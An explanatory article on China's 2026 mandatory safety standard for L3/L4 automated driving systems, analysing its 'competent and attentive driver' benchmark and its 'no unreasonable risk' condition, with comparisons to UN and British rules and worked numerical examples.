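# The competent and attentive driver benchmark in China's 2026 safety standard for automated driving

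## The standard and the terms needed to read it

GB 44721-2026 is China's mandatory national standard for the safety of automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task in place of a driver. Under the standard's central requirement, an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its users or other road users. Chinese regulators issued the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

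The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicle models for the Chinese market, organised the drafting of the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China approved and issued it. The two-part wording comes from the ministry's announcement of 4 August, which the legal news site 法治网 carried in full as *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

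### What the standard covers

The standard applies to passenger vehicles (category M) and goods vehicles (category N) that carry a Level 3 or Level 4 system. USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), a notice from a trade office for American technology companies, describes category M as cars and buses and category N as light, medium and heavy trucks. The standard therefore covers private cars with such systems as well as robotaxis.

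The levels come from a Chinese classification, GB/T 40429-2021, which broadly follows the scale of the engineering society SAE. Level 2, where the system helps and a person keeps driving, has its own mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026. GB 44721-2026 does not cover Level 5, a system that could drive anywhere a person could, or automated parking. A car that drives itself along a motorway and then parks itself in a garage would need to satisfy GB 44721-2026 only for the motorway driving. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running guide on the site NewlyPossible.org, reports that MIIT opened a separate draft mandatory standard for automated parking to comment on 20 October 2026, with a deadline of 19 December. The guide's compiler built it with the help of language models and tells readers to check it against the official documents. Small driverless vehicles that deliver parcels or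 sell snacks at low speed run under local measures, such as those of Yantai and of Shenzhen's Longgang district.

### The driving task, the levels and the conditions

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of watching the road, deciding what to do, steering, accelerating and braking. If a lorry two cars ahead brakes hard, the task includes noticing its brake lights, judging the gap, slowing down and checking whether the next lane is free. It does not include choosing the destination or when to leave.

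Automation differs from assistance in how much of the dynamic driving task the vehicle performs. Under a draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress published for comment on 28 August 2026, an automated-driving vehicle continuously performs the entire task in place of the driver, within its design operating conditions, while driver assistance helps a driver with part of it. A car that keeps its lane and distance well but relies on the driver to spot a stalled van therefore provides only assistance.

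At Level 3 (L3), or conditional automation, the system drives within set conditions and a person must be ready to take over when asked. For example, if an L3 system driving on a motorway approaches roadworks it cannot handle, it issues an intervention request, which is a call for the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person must respond promptly.

At Level 4 (L4), or high automation, the system also drives within set conditions, but it can reach a safe stop without anyone taking over. If a robotaxi with nobody in the front seats meets the same roadworks, it has to deal with them or stop safely by itself. Sun Hang, a drafter of the standard and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told a Xinhua reporter that an L4 system does not fall back on a driver in the car (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*).

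An L3 system must still act when the person fails to respond. If the driver in the first example has fainted, the car has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. According to Sun, an L3 car should stop at the side of the road, out of the way of traffic, while an L4 car has to meet the higher demand of reaching a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic.

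Both definitions use the phrase "set conditions". The Chinese term translates as "design operating conditions" and covers the roads, weather, speeds, and vehicle and user states in which the manufacturer says the system may drive. An earlier consultation draft of a guide to approving such vehicles, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, divides these conditions into the operating domain, the state of the vehicle, the state of the driver and passengers, and any other necessary conditions. The operating domain covers the surroundings, including the road, traffic, weather, light and electromagnetic environment. English-language writing on automated driving often uses the term "operational design domain", which corresponds only to the surroundings.

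A manufacturer might limit its system to dry motorways, speeds up to 80 km/h and a belted driver. Heavy rain would then put the car outside those conditions, and so would an unfastened seat belt, even though the road has not changed.

Since the manufacturer chooses the conditions, it also chooses where its system is compared with a human driver. The system in this example has to match a careful driver on a dry motorway. A buyer could not infer from a pass how it might handle a village street in snow, where it should never be driving. Article 96 of the draft traffic law would require manufacturers and importers to ensure that nobody can activate the automation outside the design operating conditions.

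### Type approval and the force of a GB standard

Type approval is the official permission a manufacturer needs before it may sell a vehicle model. It covers the design rather than each car, so a company submits a new saloon and the evidence for it once, and can then build thousands of identical cars. If that saloon has an L3 motorway system that does not meet the standard, the company cannot get approval or sell the model, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the day after the comment period on the last draft ended. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, also says that MIIT will enforce the final version through type approval.

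The prefix GB (for *guobiao*, "national standard") marks the standard as mandatory. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product that fails to comply with a mandatory standard. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended standard, which the state encourages companies to adopt but which they may, in principle, ignore. A recommended standard may not set technical requirements below the mandatory ones, so companies cannot use it to get around a mandatory standard.

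A recommended standard can become hard to avoid in practice once a binding document relies on it, and GB 44721-2026 relies on three. Third-party laboratories testing a system are to follow GB/T 41798 on the track, GB/T 44719 on the road and GB/T 47025 in simulation. Carmakers can use other methods during development, but they would be wise to try the official ones before the laboratory tests.

L3 and L4 cars in China already had binding standards to meet before GB 44721-2026. Three mandatory standards, on cybersecurity, software updates and the recording of automated-driving data, have formal effective dates of 1 January 2026. GB 44721-2026 is the first binding standard on the safety of the driving itself, and press reports often describe it as a first. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, call it China's first legally enforceable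 safety standard for L3 and L4 systems.

GB 44721-2026 is a product standard, so it governs what a manufacturer must build and prove. It does not decide who is responsible for the violation when a car runs a red light with its ADS switched on. The draft traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible, unless the company can prove that the violation was unrelated to the automated function. The draft had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and is not yet law. For compensation after a crash, the Supreme People's Court told judges in September to apply the Civil Code and the existing Road Traffic Safety Law.

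### From the 2024 text to July 2027

The new standard replaces GB/T 44721-2024, a recommended standard with almost the same number but no legal force. The older standard also applied to vehicles of categories M and N. According to the scope clause in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), it already covered the dynamic driving task, what happens when the system can no longer perform that task, and the interaction between the system and people.

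In 2025, MIIT had the national automotive standards committee start work on a mandatory successor. That year, two L3 models became the first to receive conditional permission to enter the market, before China had a binding standard for how safely such cars must drive.

A consultation draft followed in February 2026. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice of 26 March from an automotive regulation institute in Brussels, describes the standard as already published, though approval was still four months away. On 16 June the ministry reported that the approval draft, the version submitted for sign-off, was complete. It put this draft and the drafters' explanatory notes out for a last round of comment from 17 to 24 June, according to 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). The two standards authorities issued the standard on 30 July, and the ministry announced it on 4 August. The final text was public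 by 1 September, when TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) appeared. Details in reports from before 30 July come from one of the two drafts, which may differ from each other and from the final version.

New models have to comply from 1 July 2027. The June draft proposed that date, and the ministry's announcement confirms it.

SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the June draft gives models that already have approval a 13-month grace period, which would end on 1 August 2028 if counted from 1 July 2027. The August announcement gives only the 2027 date and no transition period for existing models, so a manufacturer with an approved L3 car should take its deadline from the implementation chapter of the final text, not from summaries of the draft.

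### How the document is organised

Chapter 5 sets out the technical requirements, which cover the driving task, the interaction between system and user, and what the manufacturer must tell users. Chapter 6 contains the assurance requirements, which apply to the company, not the car. Chapters 7 to 9 cover inspection of the company's assurance arrangements, of the safety case (a structured file of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough), and of the vehicle through confirmatory testing. Two short chapters then specify when vehicles count as the same type and how the standard comes into effect. Annex A covers monitoring whether an L3 driver is able to take over, annex B covers L3 highway driving, annex C covers L4, and annex D covers the safety case. This numbering is from the early-2026 draft, as IGARR lists it. The list of changes in Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments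 on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) follows the same order for the June draft, with urban expressways added to highways in the L3 annex.

Much of this is new since 2024. The recommended standard had no chapters on inspecting the company or the safety case, and no annexes specific to L3 highway driving or to L4. Its material on the safety case and confirmatory testing was in the appendices.

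### The two United Nations regulations

UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 are the United Nations' rules for automated driving systems. They were made under two different treaties, and China is a party only to the one for GTRs. Countries write a GTR into their own national rules, while countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's type approvals under it. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted the GTR at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, about five weeks before China issued its own standard. In September, the forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted a single guidance document for the GTR and the Regulation.

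MIIT says the Chinese standard is consistent with the GTR in its core technical requirements and more detailed on the boundary between L3 and L4, on informing and training users, and on a common set of test scenarios. Sun gives a test scenario with an electric bicycle as an example of a local addition. The ministry also says China led the work on the GTR, while SESEC lists China as one of six co-leaders, with the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. A system built to the UN text may not pass in China despite the shared core requirements, and SESEC advises European companies to identify the specific differences and work out what each would cost them.

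## Who the competent and attentive driver is

The Chinese standard requires the ADS to be at least as safe as an imaginary driver. The ministry's announcement, as carried by 法治网, describes this driver as 正在承担动态驾驶任务的合格且专注驾驶人, meaning a driver (驾驶人) who is up to standard (合格), focused (专注) and currently carrying out the dynamic driving task. 唐's article for Xinhua uses the same wording. Both texts summarise the standard rather than quote the clause, so a legal argument about the exact wording would need the final text.

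### The wording in translation

English versions of the phrase differ. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, uses "qualified and attentive human driver performing the driving task", and SESEC uses "competent, attentive human driver". Reuters, reporting on the first consultation draft, quoted "a qualified and focused driver".

"Focused" is the most literal translation of 专注, though English writing on road safety usually uses "attentive". The choice between "qualified" and "competent" matters more, because "qualified" may make a reader think of a driving licence, while "competent" suggests somebody who drives well. Only the Hong Kong version includes the words about performing the driving task. Reuters may have shortened its quotation, or the first draft may have lacked those words.

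Neither the announcement nor 唐's article defines the competent and attentive driver or gives a minimum experience, reaction time or crash rate. The standard could contain a definition, and a manufacturer should look for one there before relying on a translation. If there isn't one, the meaning has to come from the ordinary sense of the words and from the United Nations rules, which have a very similar benchmark.

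### "Safety level" and "at least"

"Safety level" could refer to results or to conduct. Results are crashes, injuries and deaths over some distance. Conduct is what the car does in a given situation, such as how much room it leaves or when it starts to brake. Results don't always reflect conduct. Someone could overtake on blind bends for a year, which is terrible driving, and not crash because no one happened to be coming the other way. A driver who stops properly at a red light and is hit from behind has a crash on record despite doing nothing wrong.

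When a maker applies for approval, its new model has driven too little to have a meaningful record of serious crashes, so the assessment has to rely heavily on conduct. This is reasonable only if conduct predicts crashes. The European Commission tested that in research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The researchers used SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars, which includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They checked how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving.

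One measure, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front), scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 times in 100. Time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction, scored 0.832. So conduct is quite informative about results, at least for people. An ADS may crash for reasons that rarely cause people to crash, such as mistaking a painted lorry for open sky, and a well-kept gap would not reveal that weakness.

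"At least" means that a system only has to equal the driver, but it is less clear whether it must do so in every kind of situation or only on balance. An ADS might almost never run into the car ahead but be worse than a person at understanding a police officer's hand signals. It might then be far safer than the driver on balance, yet worse at a junction where an officer is directing traffic because the lights are broken. The announcement suggests that a good average is not enough, because it adds that the standard contains safety requirements for the driving task in various scenarios. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that good motorway driving makes up for bad conduct at junctions.

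### "Competent" and "attentive"

合格 is an everyday word for passing, used for products that pass inspection and candidates who pass exams. On the narrowest reading, then, someone who passed the driving test yesterday would qualify as the benchmark driver.

Reading the adjective as "licensed" makes little sense of the requirement, because it would exclude almost nobody except unlicensed drivers, and people keep their licences whether they drive well or badly. The benchmark concerns a level of safety, so the adjective should describe how the person drives. The history of the text also supports this. In January 2026 China's delegate told the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) that the national regulation built on the draft GTR, according to session notes attached to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).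 The UN text uses the word "competent", which is not normally taken to mean "licensed".

The benchmark driver is imagined as attentive at all times, though no real driver stays attentive through every minute of a ten-hour journey. This makes the benchmark harder for a machine to meet than it may look. A computer's easiest advantage over people is that its attention does not lapse, and it loses that advantage when compared with a driver whose attention does not lapse either. The comparison then depends on the parts of driving that people do well, such as guessing from a ball in the road that a child may follow.

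The words about carrying out the driving task mean that the ADS is compared with someone who has been driving all along and already knows what is behind and in the next lane. This excludes a person who takes over from the system in an L3 car. That person may have been watching a film for an hour, so their slow reaction is not a measure of what the ADS should have been able to do.

### Average drivers, ideal drivers and the goal for 2030

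The average driver is worse than the one in the standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers as a whole have 100 crashes per 100 million kilometres, and that impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of that distance but have 40 of the crashes. Everybody else then has 60 crashes in 90 million kilometres, or about 67 per 100 million. An ADS with 80 crashes per 100 million kilometres would beat the average driver by a fifth, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as "safer than human drivers", but it would crash more often than the attentive driver in the Chinese standard.

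The benchmark is also set well below the best possible driver. An ADS does not have to match a rally champion, who can catch a skid that would defeat most careful commuters. Nor does it have to perform as well as its sensors allow. A car with radar may detect a stopped lorry in the dark long before a person could see it by headlight, but the car still meets the benchmark if it waits to brake until a good human driver would have braked. Whether that delay is acceptable falls under the second condition, on unreasonable risk.

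Chinese industrial policy has the more ambitious-sounding goal of making vehicles with an ADS substantially safer than human drivers by 2030. MIIT and eight other government bodies (2026) set the goal in *智能网联新能源汽车产业发展“十五五”规划*, an industry plan dated 9 September. *智能网联新能源汽车产业发展“十五五”规划定下目标*, a Shanghai Securities News article by 李 and 田 (2026), describes it as the first of its kind in Chinese car policy. Experts told 李 and 田 that meeting a minimum level of safety used to be enough, but that everybody must now exceed it.

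That overstates the change, since the goal is not a condition for approving a car. Officials still describe the binding rules as a floor. *新能源汽车驶向智能未来* (经济日报, 2026) quotes Zhu Meina, a deputy director in the market regulator's standards department, calling the two new mandatory standards on automated driving and driver assistance a "floor".

The plan also uses a different comparator, "human drivers", which without an adjective most naturally means drivers as they are, including drunk ones. On the invented figures above, an ADS that merely matched the attentive driver would have a third fewer crashes than drivers in general. The plan's goal could therefore be easier to meet than the standard's, even though it sounds harder, depending on how large an improvement "substantially" requires. The plan puts no number on that improvement, although it sets precise targets for fuel consumption (3.3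 litres per 100 km) and for new-energy cars' share of sales (70%). Guo Shougang, who directs the responsible department at MIIT, explained the goals to the press without the comparison to human drivers. In 经济日报's account, the goal is only that the safety of vehicles with an ADS improve greatly.

The plan also differs from the standard in scope, because it concerns the whole vehicle rather than the driving system. Zhang Hongzhi, board secretary of the parts company Pengling, told Li and Tian that outperforming human drivers takes more than better algorithms. Zhang gave the example of heat management. If it fails, the car's chips slow down, and the system may stop detecting its surroundings or misinterpret them.

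### What changed from the 2024 standard

The general requirements of the older recommended standard, GB/T 44721-2024, fill fourteen clauses in Code of China's translation, and none of them compares the ADS with a person. They require an active ADS to create no unreasonable safety risk, obey the traffic rules and meet the reasonable expectations of other road users. It must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must limit the harm where a collision is inevitable. The standard also has a normative annex of special safety requirements, which could contain a comparison with a person.

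The condition about unreasonable risk was therefore already there in 2024, and the 2026 standard added the driver. This addition matters because "preventable" means little until someone specifies by whom. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second can prevent collisions that no person could, and a novice will fail to prevent some that an experienced driver would easily avoid. Under the 2024 clause, a manufacturer and an inspector could agree that a system must avoid every preventable collision and still disagree, in nearly every actual case, about whether the collision was preventable. The 2026 benchmark gives them a driver to judge by, though this is only a modest improvement if they imagine different drivers.

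### "Competent and careful" in the United Nations rules and in British law

The UN rules have their own comparator, the competent and careful human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft made it a central principle that an ADS perform at least as well as this driver and be free from unreasonable safety risk. Japan's transport ministry, in a slide titled *レベル３，４自動運転に関する国際基準*, credits Japan with proposing the comparator and expects the rules to take effect around January 2027. UN News (2026), reporting the adoption in June, shortened the phrase to "a competent human driver", omitting "careful".

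The Chinese standard's use of "attentive" rather than "careful" is weak evidence that it sets a different benchmark. The words do differ in meaning. Attention concerns what a driver notices, while care concerns how much margin the driver leaves, so someone weaving through traffic at high speed may be completely focused without being careful. A Chinese drafter who wanted plain "careful" could have written 谨慎. But the ministry describes the core requirements as consistent with the GTR, and the Japanese phrase for the UN driver uses 注意深い, which covers both ideas. A company that cited the Chinese adjective to defend a fast, alert, risky ADS would also have to satisfy the condition on unreasonable risk.

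British law uses the UN's two adjectives in reverse order. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already knew both adjectives from the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. That test covers only conduct on the day, so a bad overtake is careless even if the driver has a clean thirty-year record. The 2024 Act refers to a "level of safety" and to "drivers" in the plural, so it is easier to read as comparing results as well as conduct.

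### The 2026 guidance on the comparator

How manufacturers should apply "competent and careful" was still under discussion weeks before the UN rules passed. On 31 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed new explanatory text for paragraph 3.2.3(b), where the term appears. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept and account for national differences. They could do so in different ways, including reference driver and behaviour-based approaches.

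In a reference driver approach, a company describes the careful driver precisely, for example with a set reaction time, and checks which collisions that driver would have avoided. In a behaviour-based approach, it lists what a careful driver does and shows that the ADS does it. If a van cuts in, a company using the first approach calculates whether the reference driver could have stopped in time. A company using the second checks that the ADS eases off and opens the gap again, as a careful driver would, whether or not a collision was close.

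A fuller version of the text, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on the competent and careful driver, describes the comparator as a general, technology-neutral concept. It says the right approach, or mix of approaches, may vary with the company's safety concept and the structure of its argument, and it does not presume that any single approach is better. Companies that use data about real drivers should select, process and interpret it appropriately. A raw sample represents average drivers, so someone has to decide which trips to remove before the rest can represent competent and careful ones, and each decision changes the benchmark.

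The working party GRVA approved the guidance at its session of 14 to 18 September. According to the session report in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), it asked the secretariat to send GRVA-26-09/Rev.1 to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. The session report does not reproduce the passage on the comparator, so it does not show whether the fuller text survived unchanged.

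Another revision of the guidance circulated in November. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists two changes, a new interpretation of performing the driving task in "real time" and the deletion of item H4. It mentions no change to the comparator. The guidance will not be binding even after adoption. Discussion of how to apply the rules also continues in a new GRVA workshop, which first met on 15 October. GlobalAutoRegs lists China and the United Kingdom as the workshop's links to the group that drafts amendments.

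### For and against an open concept

The best reason for leaving the concept open is that it has to cover many kinds of vehicles and places. The Chinese phrase applies to both a hatchback in a city and a forty-tonne truck on a motorway, and a careful truck driver leaves gaps that would be far too long for a hatchback. If regulators fixed one reaction time and one braking force for everybody, companies would design to those numbers, and a system could pass while driving badly in situations the numbers didn't cover.

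An open concept also suits the UN rules. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March that these rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. An open concept can also still apply when the technology changes. GRVA's experts have begun to discuss end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. The comparison with a careful driver applies to a car with such a system without any changes, because it concerns how the car drives and not its software.

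The company under assessment helps to choose the driver its system is compared with. Two manufacturers could therefore win approval using different imaginary drivers, one of whom reacts faster and slows down earlier. Buyers would see the same approval on both cars. The guidance presumes no approach to be better than another, so it offers little help to an assessor who thinks a company's driver sets too low a standard. Under the UN Regulation's mutual recognition, other countries would also accept approvals based on one authority's lenient view of the careful driver.

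The assessment rules may not make up for this. In a paper dated 30 September, the United Kingdom identified requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper does not single out the driver benchmark, but a benchmark based on an open concept depends more on good assessment than a numerical one would.

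Much of the dispute goes away if one separates the method a company uses from the level of driving it must meet. One company can use simulation and another a list of behaviours with little harm, provided that both must meet the same level. A choice of method would do harm if it lowered that level unnoticed. China has some protection against this because it approves vehicles itself and its common test scenarios put every system through some of the same situations, however the maker defines the driver. The objection is therefore stronger against the UN Regulation than against the Chinese standard, though it still applies in China to all the driving that the common scenarios do not cover.

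### Three hard cases

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of a car. The driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 14 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 48 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops after roughly 13 metres, before reaching the child. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds but is travelling at 50 km/h still hits the child, at about 23 km/h.

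The ADS reacts much faster than the person who slowed down, but it does worse. The result therefore depends on whether the imaginary driver slows down beside parked vans, and the word "attentive" does not settle that. An attentive driver notices the van and perhaps a school sign, but lifting off the accelerator before anybody has appeared takes care, or competence in a fairly broad sense. The ADS in this example is better than a driver who is only alert but fails against one who is also careful, and its maker cannot fix that failure with faster sensors alone.

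In a city where people ride electric bicycles the wrong way every day, a competent driver expects it. The rider is breaking the rules, but that does not excuse a driver who should have anticipated it. A car at 40 km/h takes 12 seconds to close a 50-metre gap when catching up with a bicycle doing 25 km/h, but under 3 seconds if the bicycle is coming towards it. Before turning out of a side street, a competent driver looks both ways along the cycle lane, even though bicycles are supposed to come from only one direction.

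A driver trained in a place with few electric bicycles might not look for them, yet might be competent at home. "National specificities" should therefore mean that an ADS developed on foreign roads is compared with a driver who knows Chinese roads. The electric-bicycle test that Sun Hang mentioned to 唐 requires some of that local knowledge, though 唐's article does not say which way the bicycle is going.

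Fog is a harder case, because a competent driver might stay at home when visibility is down to 30 metres. Deciding when to leave is not part of the dynamic driving task, and the driver in the Chinese phrase is by definition already driving. Read literally, the benchmark therefore compares the ADS with a good driver who is out in the fog anyway. Even a skilled driver is in considerable danger there, so matching that driver is a low standard. The other reading compares the ADS with the driver who stayed at home and had no crash, which is a standard no moving vehicle can meet.

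Neither reading is much use, which suggests that comparison with a human driver is the wrong way to decide whether the car should drive. The design operating conditions are better suited to that decision, since a manufacturer can exclude dense fog from them. The harder case is a manufacturer that includes dense fog because its radar works well there. The manufacturer could be right, and the car might be safer in fog than any person. But the comparison would then be of very little help in deciding whether the car should be on the road, and the manufacturer would have to defend the trip under the condition on unreasonable risk.

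## What "no unreasonable risk" adds

An ADS can match the competent and attentive driver and still fail the Chinese standard, because it must also avoid creating unreasonable risk. In the wording 唐 reports, the system must at the same time (同时) pose no unreasonable safety risk (不合理安全风险) to users (用户) or other road users.

### Whom the condition protects

"Other road users" covers anybody the car might meet, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. "Users" is less clear. It could mean only the person operating the ADS, which would leave out passengers. The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026) translates it as "vehicle occupants", a term also used in the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex. This wider reading makes more sense, because robotaxi passengers don't operate the ADS and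 a safety rule for robotaxis should protect them.

Passengers can be hurt without a collision. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lists hard braking, moving doors, electric shock and fire, and even an assault or a medical emergency on board. An assault is hard to count as a risk under the Chinese standard, because the driving system hardly causes it. Hard braking is relevant because the standard applies to buses, and a bus that stops suddenly for a plastic bag could break a standing passenger's hip.

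### How engineers measure risk and set a limit

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which counts injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm. The probability of harm depends on how often a hazard arises, how much time the vehicle spends where it could hurt somebody, and how likely it is that the danger can still be controlled.

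Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ADS overlooks what is in front of it once every 1,000 hours. A pedestrian is there in one case out of 100, and a separate emergency brake fails to prevent the collision in one case out of 10. The car then hits a pedestrian once every million hours. If the same car drives only near schools, where a pedestrian is in front of it in one case out of 10, it hits one every 100,000 hours. The severity of a collision depends largely on speed.

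Two international standards deal with different sources of such hazards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera that low sun can blind. The 2024 Chinese standard, in Code of China's translation, cites national standards on both subjects.

The calculation gives the size of a risk but not the acceptable limit. Under ISO 26262, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. Companies apply this principle by ranking hazards and setting acceptance criteria. If the criterion for the example above were one pedestrian hit in ten million hours, the car would miss it by a factor of ten. Its maker could improve the detector, lower the car's speed near pedestrians or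 exclude some streets from the design operating conditions, and then calculate again. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper on approving deployments, describes the final decision as an assessment of residual risk.

The same reasoning can apply after a car is on sale. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN guidance, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it poses one within the system's declared operating domain. A car that occasionally brakes too gently would not automatically fail.

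### Positive risk balance and preventable collisions

A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm in total than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for approval in its 2017 report. An industry paper published by BMW Group collected methods for demonstrating it in L3 and L4 systems.

Because the balance is a total, a gain for one group can cancel out a loss for another. The condition on unreasonable risk need not allow this. HORIBA MIRA treats the two ideas separately, saying that new driving technology should not expose road users to unreasonable risk and should also support the social goal of making road transport safe for everyone. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement safety principles* (2026) likewise has separate chapters on setting the safety standard and on overall improvement in road safety.

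The 2024 Chinese standard prohibits reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions (clause 4.11). One such collision breaks the rule, even if the system then drives a billion kilometres without another. Risk covers what happens over many trips, so it also includes collisions that nobody could have prevented once they began to unfold. It includes harm without a collision too, such as the bus passenger's broken hip.

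The ministry's announcement does not mention the collision rule, so anyone relying on the rule would need to check whether it is still in the final text of GB 44721-2026, which TechNode reports is public. The draft UN rule is blunter. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, quotes its requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Engineers often test whether a collision was preventable by simulating a careful driver in the same situation.

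### Whether one condition implies the other

Under some European rules, the two conditions are nearly the same. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for L3 systems, and the EU regulation both define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", as quoted by Nolte and colleagues. A system that is as safe overall as the careful driver cannot pose an unreasonable risk in this sense. If GB 44721-2026 used the same definition, its second condition would add almost nothing to the first.

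The announcement does not define "unreasonable risk", but its wording suggests two separate requirements, because "at the same time" would be an odd way to repeat a point. If "unreasonable" has its ordinary engineering meaning, a system could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Matching a good driver is not enough, as the example of the car with radar shows. The car detects a stopped lorry early but brakes only when a good driver would. The risk it runs by waiting is hard to call reasonable, because braking earlier would have removed that risk with almost no drawback.

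An ADS can also fail the comparison without creating an unreasonable risk. Imagine a shuttle that never exceeds 15 km/h. It would bruise one passenger's knee per million kilometres with a careful driver, and two with an ADS. Many people would accept the extra bruise for a bus service that would not otherwise run, but the shuttle would still fail the Chinese benchmark because the ADS is less safe than the driver.

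Nolte and colleagues point out that the public accepts some risks when it sees enough benefit in return. The view that any harm a careful driver would have avoided is unreasonable for that very reason leaves out these benefits. The European definition comes close to this view.

### A system that protects drivers and endangers pedestrians

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are injury crashes per 100 million km.

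| | Reference driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with cars | 40 | 10 |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

If the driver benchmark applies to overall performance, the system passes easily, with 40% fewer injury crashes than the driver. It also has a positive risk balance if every injury crash counts the same. If the benchmark applies to each scenario separately, the system fails because it hits twice as many pedestrians as the driver would. The announcement refers to requirements in various scenarios, which favours this stricter reading.

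Under the condition on unreasonable risk, an assessor would have to find out why the extra ten pedestrian crashes happen and what it would take to prevent them. If the system misses people in dark clothes at night, and a better sensor would solve most of the problem, selling the car without that sensor would be very hard to defend. It also matters that the risk falls on pedestrians, who did not choose the car and do not get a ride from it.

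The extra pedestrian crashes look unreasonable while the manufacturer could restrict the ADS to motorways, where it would meet hardly any pedestrians and could keep much of its advantage with cars. Refusing approval would mean 20 more injury crashes for every 100 million km that people then drive themselves, and those victims matter too. A defender of the aggregate reading would therefore have a strong argument if the only choice were between this system and no system.

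The total is also less favourable than it seems, because it ignores severity. If one in 50 crashes with cars and one in 10 crashes with pedestrians are fatal, the reference driver causes 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 fatal crashes and the ADS causes 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2. The ADS would then cause 22% more fatal crashes than the reference driver, despite causing 40% fewer injury crashes.

More generally, suppose a pedestrian crash is *w* times as bad as a crash with a car. The driver then causes a total harm of 40 + 10*w* and the system causes 10 + 20*w*, so the system does more harm when *w* is greater than 3. A company that advertises a positive risk balance should therefore say how it weighs different kinds of crashes.

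### A situation that is dangerous for good drivers too

In the reverse case, the ADS is exactly as good as the competent driver, but even that driver is in danger. Suppose a route includes a left turn across a fast country road, just after a bend that hides the oncoming traffic. Competent drivers have one serious crash per 100,000 turns there, and the ADS has the same rate. A detour through a junction with traffic lights takes two minutes longer and cuts the rate to one in a million, including the risk of the extra distance.

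The system meets the driver benchmark on either reading. The rule on preventable collisions may not help, since once the turn has begun, nobody could avoid a car that comes round the bend. Not turning would have prevented the collision, but by that test nearly every collision is preventable. The condition on unreasonable risk does apply, because the danger is considerable and easy to avoid.

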